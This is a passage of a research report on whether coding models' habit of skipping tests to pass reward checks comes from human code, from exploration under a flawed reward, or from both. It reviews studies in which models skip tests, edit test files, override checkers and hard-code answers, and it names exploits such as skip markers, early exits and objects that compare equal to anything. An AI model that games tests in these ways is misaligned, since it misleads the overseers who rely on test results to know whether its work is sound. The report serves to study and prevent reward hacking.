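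Another approach is conditional pretraining, which adds labels or explanations to the training documents. Tan and colleagues cite Korbak and colleagues (2023) and Maini and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this can improve a model's later behaviour. They also cite a case study of reward hacking in which removing explanatory context from the training data increased hacking. That finding is consistent with the insecure-code control, and it's a reason to be careful about stripping comments and commit messages from code.

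Labelling skips would be harder than labelling toxic text, though. Wichers and colleagues note that these methods need someone to mark which outputs are desirable. A program could label a file with its project name and date, but someone would still have to check whether the export test really can't run on Windows.

### What carries over to human skips

If the analogy holds, a model trained on skips with visible reasons should skip less often where no reason is present than a model trained on the same skips without them. It should also be less likely to game tests in other ways. Unexplained skips would then have an outsized effect. Suppose 60 of 100 training skips have a clear explanation and 40 have none. With the pushes of 0.2 and 0.9 from earlier, the explained skips contribute 12 units and the unexplained ones 36. The unexplained skips would make up two fifths of the examples but account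 for three quarters of the push towards skipping.

The analogy may not hold this neatly. In the inoculation experiments, every relevant example included the excuse, in nearly the same words and in the same document. In repositories, the reason for skipping a test is often missing, out of date or recorded somewhere else.

Another difference is that an inoculation prompt comes before the bad answer, so it can make the answer less surprising. The reason in a skip marker usually comes after the skip has begun, so only an earlier comment, commit message or issue could have the same effect.

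Human skips are also mostly legitimate. The experiments used excuses to contain behaviour that the researchers didn't want, but a good coding model should learn to skip a test that needs Windows. Examples of such skips don't suggest malice, so the model may not need an excuse to protect it from them. However, Tan and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art and music caused some broad misalignment, so harmless-looking data can have unexpected effects.

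The experiments also didn't require the models to check whether an excuse was true, such as whether the user really taught a class. At most, the models could learn to associate a kind of text with an act, and a false reason for skipping a test can contain the same kind of text as a true one. Developers can remove an inoculation prompt before release, but they can't remove TODOs and ticket numbers from the projects in which an agent works. The agent can even write such a comment itself before it adds the skip.

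A direct test would take three copies of one partly trained model and train each on a different version of the same human-written code. The first version would have the real reason before each skip, the second would have no reasons, and the third would have the reasons swapped between tests, so that the wording stayed natural but no longer matched the facts. The researcher would then give each model the century test with a valid reason, a false reason and no reason.

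If models trained with the real reasons made fewer unexplained skips than models trained with no reasons, seeing the reasons would have kept the models from skipping tests as broadly. If training with swapped reasons reduced unexplained skips just as much, the models would have learned to rely on whether a reason was given, not whether it was true.

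## Where do skip exploits in reinforcement learning come from?

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a coding model that learned during reinforcement learning to earn its reward by making unit tests skip.

A report of a skip exploit doesn't show where the model got the idea. The model may have picked up the habit of skipping failing tests from human code. It may have found the skip by trial and error under a faulty reward. Or it may have learned skipping from human code as an ordinary tool, then learned to use it for evasion because the reward favored that. No published experiment appears to have distinguished between these explanations for skips, although several have examined where other exploits come from.

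### Two senses of "gaming prior"

A gaming prior is a model's tendency to game tests before reinforcement learning begins. In the weak sense, the model occasionally skips tests evasively, while in the strong sense it favours skipping in situations where doing so is evasive.

To find evidence for the weak sense, a researcher can give the initial policy a failing test to fix and sample rollouts until a skip appears. If the model skips in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, sampling about 3,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one skip. Finding none in 3,000 wouldn't prove that the rate is zero. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so a more practical threshold than a nonzero rate is whether the skip is likely to appear at least once during a normal training run.

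The strong sense requires a comparison between situations. The table shows how often three invented models skip the same test before reinforcement learning.

| Initial policy | Test passes | Test fails, valid reason to skip | Test fails, task is to fix it | Gaming prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips at random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Weak sense only |
| Skips mostly with good reason | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | Weak sense only |
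| Skips whatever fails | 0.1% | 30% | 25% | Strong sense |

The last model skips a test because it fails, whether or not there is a good reason to skip it. A stricter standard would also require that the model skip failing tests more often than it repairs or reports the fault.

Both senses concern the model before reinforcement learning, so a high skipping rate afterwards doesn't establish either. *ImpossibleBench* can't show whether either holds, because it tested finished models that had presumably already been through reinforcement learning.

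### How training amplifies a rare skip

Suppose the initial policy skips evasively in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, and training samples 64 rollouts for each task. The chance that one group of 64 contains at least one such skip is

1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 0.06

For 100 groups, or 6,400 rollouts, the chance is

1 − 0.999^6400 ≈ 0.998

so training will almost certainly produce an evasive skip, and on average it will produce six or seven.

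The size of the resulting push depends on what else is in the group. The advantage used earlier was a rollout's reward minus the group's average. A popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, *s*, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

If the skip is the only one of 64 rollouts to earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 1/64 and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The skip's advantage is about 7.9, and each of the other 63 rollouts gets about −0.13. If *k* of *n* rollouts earn the reward, each rewarded rollout's advantage is √((n − k)/k).

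| Rewarded rollouts in a group of 64, including one skip | Advantage of the skip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0 |

The method therefore reinforces the same skip about eight times as strongly on a task that the model otherwise never solves as on one that it solves about half the time. Some versions leave out the standard deviation, which lowers the two values to 0.98 and 0.5. How much the model changes in either case depends on the learning rate and other settings.

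These figures assume that the scoring rule rewards a skip, as the no-failure rule does.

Reinforcement learning can quickly amplify a hack that is already common. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that an automatic checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run sampled only 320 responses. But hacks already made up 56.2% of the accepted answers at the start, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a skip would spread if it began in one in a thousand responses.

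### The case for human code as the source of the habit

Developers often disable a test because it fails. In the Java sample, 40% of the disabled tests were failing when they were disabled. A model trained to predict such edits could learn that a skip often follows a failure, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen this tendency.

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns from pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. The solutions in three of the datasets had recognisable formats, so the researchers could tell which dataset an answer resembled. They then rewarded the models only for correct answers, whatever the format. A model with 150 million parameters soon wrote nearly all its answers in a single format.

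The model didn't always converge on the most common format. In one run, 28% of the answers at the start were in the TinyGSM format and 62% were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format, but the model converged on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its answers in that format had been less accurate.

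Pretraining data can therefore affect how a model behaves after reinforcement learning without much changing how it behaves beforehand. Two coding models that start out skipping tests equally rarely might still develop different habits during reinforcement learning if one saw many more skipped tests in pretraining.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found something similar with reasoning habits. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Both models' scores started low, but reinforcement learning raised Qwen to about 60% and Llama to only 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did.

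To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers further pretrained one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text with many examples of them, and another copy on the same amount of text with few. After reinforcement learning, the first copy did about as well as Qwen, while the second improved little.

In a related experiment, worked examples with wrong answers helped as much as those with right answers, provided they showed the right habits. Models can apparently learn a way of working from examples that fail. By analogy, a coding model could learn to skip tests from human code, whether or not the developers had valid reasons for skipping them.

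The analogy is imperfect, though, because checking an answer is the same habit wherever it occurs, while whether a skip is evasive depends on the task. Evidence that models inherit habits from text therefore doesn't show that they inherit evasion from text in which most skips are legitimate.

### What a few bad examples can do

*Countdown-Code* gives a more direct test, though with a different exploit. In its arithmetic task, the Countdown puzzle described earlier, the model writes its expression in `solution.py`, but it can also change the target number there or tamper with the test in `test.py`. The model is rewarded in training for passing the test, with a small additional reward for formatting. The researchers also checked whether the expression was correct, but didn't use the result in training.

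They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight existing models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. All eight had presumably been trained on a lot of human code, so if that were enough to create a strong habit of gaming tests, more of them should have learned to hack. The puzzle is a limited test of this, however, because it is not much like the projects in which people skip tests.

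The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. When o4-mini couldn't solve the puzzle, it sometimes cheated without being asked to.

After fine-tuning on these few examples, the models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned to exploit the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, so the examples weren't enough for every model. When the researchers removed the hacks from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, the model almost never hacked.

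The effect also appeared in tasks outside the puzzle. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems, and the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem. They measured how many of the solutions that passed these visible tests were hacks.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.38 |

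These increases come from both stages together. GPT-5-nano labeled which solutions were hacks, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. The fine-tuned models had mostly overridden the checker in the puzzle, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers to the visible tests, so they seem to have learned something broader than a single exploit.

*Countdown-Code* calls the result of the fine-tuning a "hacking prior". It is a prior in this report's weak sense, because the models hardly ever hacked until they were rewarded for it. The result supports the idea that earlier examples can prepare a model to game tests. But the examples came from another model and were clearly evasive, so they only partly resemble a developer's legitimate skips. They also point to a source that the three explanations omit, since a coding model could learn evasive skipping from another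 model's rollouts rather than from human code.

### The case for exploration under a flawed reward

A faulty reward can make gaming worthwhile regardless of what text a model was trained on. *Multi-Reward Hacking* cites a definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a measured reward is hackable if some change in the policy raises it while lowering the true reward.

The no-failure rule meets this definition. A model that repairs 60% of its tasks and leaves the failure in place in the rest scores 0.6 on both the measured and the true reward. If training leads it to skip every failing test instead, its measured reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 0.

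Two of the *Countdown-Code* models found an exploit without bad examples. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone. In every hack it changed the target, usually to a number it had reached. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead overrode the checker in nearly every hack. A model can therefore find an exploit through exploration alone, but examples influence which exploit it adopts.

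*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) examines what models learn before their reward hacking becomes visible. Training under a faulty reward taught the models to judge separately whether an answer was correct and whether the scorer would accept it. The paper calls this ability a learned precursor to reward hacking. If that is right, reinforcement learning can build part of the exploit as well as strengthen an existing habit.

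A model can find `@pytest.mark.skip` through exploration only because it already knows the syntax, whether from human code, documentation or other tests in the project. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of writing a particular five-token skip marker would be 1 in 10^25. On the exploration view, the model therefore needs a gaming prior in the weak sense but not in the strong sense.

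### Does the initial rate predict when hacking takes over?

If exploration is the main source, hacks that are rare at the start should take longer to spread. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Jessica Li, tested this with planted words. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned extra reward for using a particular word, but it was not told about the bonus.

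| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of the stories after 100 steps. Li concludes that no rate is low enough to make a hack safe, as long as the model sometimes produces it. The lowest rates are probably imprecise, because they match counts of one, two and three stories in 640. One more story would have doubled the rate for "Tuesday".

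The difficulty of the visible task also mattered. In another version, the model had to follow several writing rules and earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When it had to meet every rule to get any credit for the visible task, it almost never succeeded, and use of the hidden word became dominant after 38 steps. With seven rules and partial credit, this took 77 steps. The advantage formula may explain the difference, because it reinforces a hack more strongly when few other rollouts earn any reward.

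Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the same question using 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the scorer would accept a test function written by the model itself. In the others, the model only had to pass the few examples in the problem statement. The researchers recorded the first step at which hacking reached half of the rollouts, and called it the onset.

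The initial hacking rate didn't determine the onset. A model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the halfway point than one that hacked less. For the same initial policy, the onset also varied with task order, learning rate and the number of rollouts per task. It differed even between runs with identical settings.

More rollouts per task could make hacking start earlier, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. Some runs used as many as 1,024 rollouts per step, instead of the usual 256. Putting the easy tasks first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard tasks then come together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

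The runs were also long enough that even a rare hack could turn up. They contained more than 19.3 million rollouts in total, an average of about 59,000 per run. In a run of average length, a skip that occurs in 1 in 100,000 rollouts would have a 45% chance of appearing at least once, and one that occurs in 1 in a million would have a 6% chance.

SimHack's result conflicts less with Li's than it might seem, because Li changed only the rewarded word, whereas Deng and colleagues also varied the training settings. An initial rate that is informative when other things are equal can be a poor guide when they aren't. Deng and colleagues cite Li as finding the initial rate informative, and their simulator uses the initial rates of correct and hacked solutions as inputs to predict the onset before a run begins.

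A model that rarely skips tests before reinforcement learning could still develop skip exploits during training. If it skips tests often at the start, that wouldn't prove that the initial policy was the main cause of later exploits.

### The case for a neutral tool

A model might learn from human code to skip tests mostly for good reasons. Reinforcement learning might then extend this habit to evasive skips, because both kinds of skip earn the same reward under a rule that only checks that no tests fail.

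This might happen even in a model that starts with good judgment. Suppose a model skips 12.9% of failing tests when there is a valid reason and 0.1% when there isn't. The log-odds of a probability *q* are log(q/(1 − q)), so this model's log-odds of skipping are 5 units higher when there is a valid reason. Suppose training then adds the same amount to the log-odds in both situations, because both skips earn the same reward.

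| Added to the log-odds | Skips with a valid reason | Skips without one | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 0.1% | 13 |
| 4 | 89% | 5.2% | 84 |
| 7 | 99% | 52% | 47 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 4 |

Early in training, the model seems to be getting better at skipping only with good reason. Later, it skips almost as often without a valid reason as with one, although a valid reason still adds the same 5 units. Real training wouldn't push equally toward skipping in both cases. It would probably strengthen justified skips first, because the model makes them more often at the start, but nothing in the reward would preserve the distinction between justified and unjustified skips.

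The best evidence that knowledge and reward work together comes from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Its four models were trained on nearly 47,000 synthetic documents about the testing environment, which mentioned ways to trick a Python test runner but described them as misaligned. The models then went through ordinary instruction training on data filtered to remove examples that mentioned the tricks, and they hacked during the reinforcement learning that followed.

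The controls make this more convincing, because models that had only the reinforcement learning or only the documents rarely passed the faulty tests. So on those problems, models seldom found a working exploit through exploration alone, and seldom used the exploits they knew about without a reward. Describing the exploits as misaligned evidently didn't keep the models from using them once training rewarded them.

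Human code could have a weaker or stronger effect than these documents. The documents explained how each trick affected the tests, while a skip marker in a project usually comes with no explanation of how it affects scoring. However, a model trained on ordinary test logs may already have learned that a suite with skipped tests can still pass. Skips are also far more common in human code than these tricks are, and most skips look harmless.

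Reinforcement learning could also teach a model when to use each strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining for different problems. A coding model might learn to repair easy faults and skip the tests for hard ones. Its skips would then look selective, but they would depend on how hard the repair was rather than on whether there was a valid reason to skip. A researcher could detect this by comparing how often the model skips tests on hard tasks with a valid reason to skip and on equally hard tasks without one.

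The neutral-tool view fits the existing evidence best. It explains why most of the *Countdown-Code* models didn't hack under reinforcement learning alone, and why knowledge of a trick had little effect until a reward favoured it. The habit view may still be right for some models, because people often skip failing tests. The two views make different predictions about how often a coding model skips evasively before reinforcement learning starts, which nobody seems to have measured.

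### Few of these experiments involve skips

Of the hacking studies discussed here, only the OpenAI report describes a skip exploit. The others describe exploits that may spread the same way but have a different history in human code.

| Study | What the model exploited | Relation to test skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Tests that could be made to skip | Direct example, but its origin is unknown |
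| *Countdown-Code* | Editable test and puzzle files | Also changes the test, but the test still runs |
| Deng and colleagues | Self-written tests and visible examples | No skips |
| Prime Intellect | A secretly rewarded word | No code or tests |
| *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* | Early exit, objects equal to anything, altered test reports | Early exit also keeps assertions from running |

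The difference could matter because almost nobody writes an object that compares equal to everything for an ordinary purpose. A model has little reason to use one outside testing, so it may associate the trick with cheating from the start. Skipping a test has many legitimate uses, which could make it more likely to turn up during exploration and harder for the model to recognise as a hack.

### The missing pretraining experiment

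Researchers could directly test where skip exploits come from by pretraining matched models on three versions of the same human code, then giving them identical reinforcement learning. The first version would keep the skips and their reasons. The second would keep the skips but remove the reasons, including comments, commit messages and linked issues. The third would contain no skips.

The three explanations lead to different predictions.

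| Explanation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning under the no-failure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human code supplies the habit | Models that saw skips already skip some tests they should fix | They hack sooner, mainly by skipping, than the model that saw none |
| Exploration finds the exploit | All three models rarely skip evasively | All three start gaming the tests at about the same time, perhaps in different ways |
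| Human code supplies a neutral tool | The model that saw skips with reasons skips mainly when a reason is valid | Both models that saw skips use them evasively, while the third does so later or uses another exploit |

Deleting only the skip markers would leave tests in the data that look active but can't pass. It would be better to replace each affected file or edit with a similar one that has no skip, and to keep the total amount of code the same. Documentation needs separate treatment, because a model could learn how `pytest.skip` works from a manual without seeing how developers use it. A fourth model, trained on the manual but no human skips, would help separate knowledge of the tool from the habit of using it.

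The experiments by Zhao and Gandhi suggest two ways to do this. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch, which gives full control over the training data, but their models had at most a billion parameters and worked on school mathematics. Short repair tasks with one failing test might suit models of that size, since Deng and colleagues observed hacking in a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Gandhi's experiment used extra pretraining on an existing model, which takes less compute. But an existing model's training data almost certainly included many skips, so this method can't provide a model trained without them.

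The reinforcement learning would need some tasks with a valid reason to skip and some without. The researcher could measure the difference in skipping rates between the two before, during and after training, to see whether it grows and collapses as in the invented example. Each model would also need several runs. Deng and colleagues used ten for each recipe in their main test, because runs with identical settings could have quite different onsets.

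Even then, it would be hard to say why the models differed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that changing a model's fine-tuning data also changes how it responds to later updates, so the initial hacking rate can't be singled out as the cause. The same would apply to changes in pretraining. One remedy is to briefly fine-tune a copy of the model that saw no skips until it skips as often as the model trained on the original code. If the two then developed alike, the initial rate would probably explain the effect. If they didn't, pretraining on human skips would have changed the model in some way beyond its initial rate, as the doubled OpenMathInstruct1 data seems to have done.

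The model trained without reasons would need a similar check. The inoculation experiments suggest that a visible excuse can limit how broadly a model learns a behaviour, so removing the reasons might increase both how often the model skips tests at first and how willing it is to cheat in general. The researcher should also count deleted tests, rewritten assertions and early exits. If the model that saw no skips deleted tests as often as the others skipped them, human skips would have determined how the models cheated but not how often.
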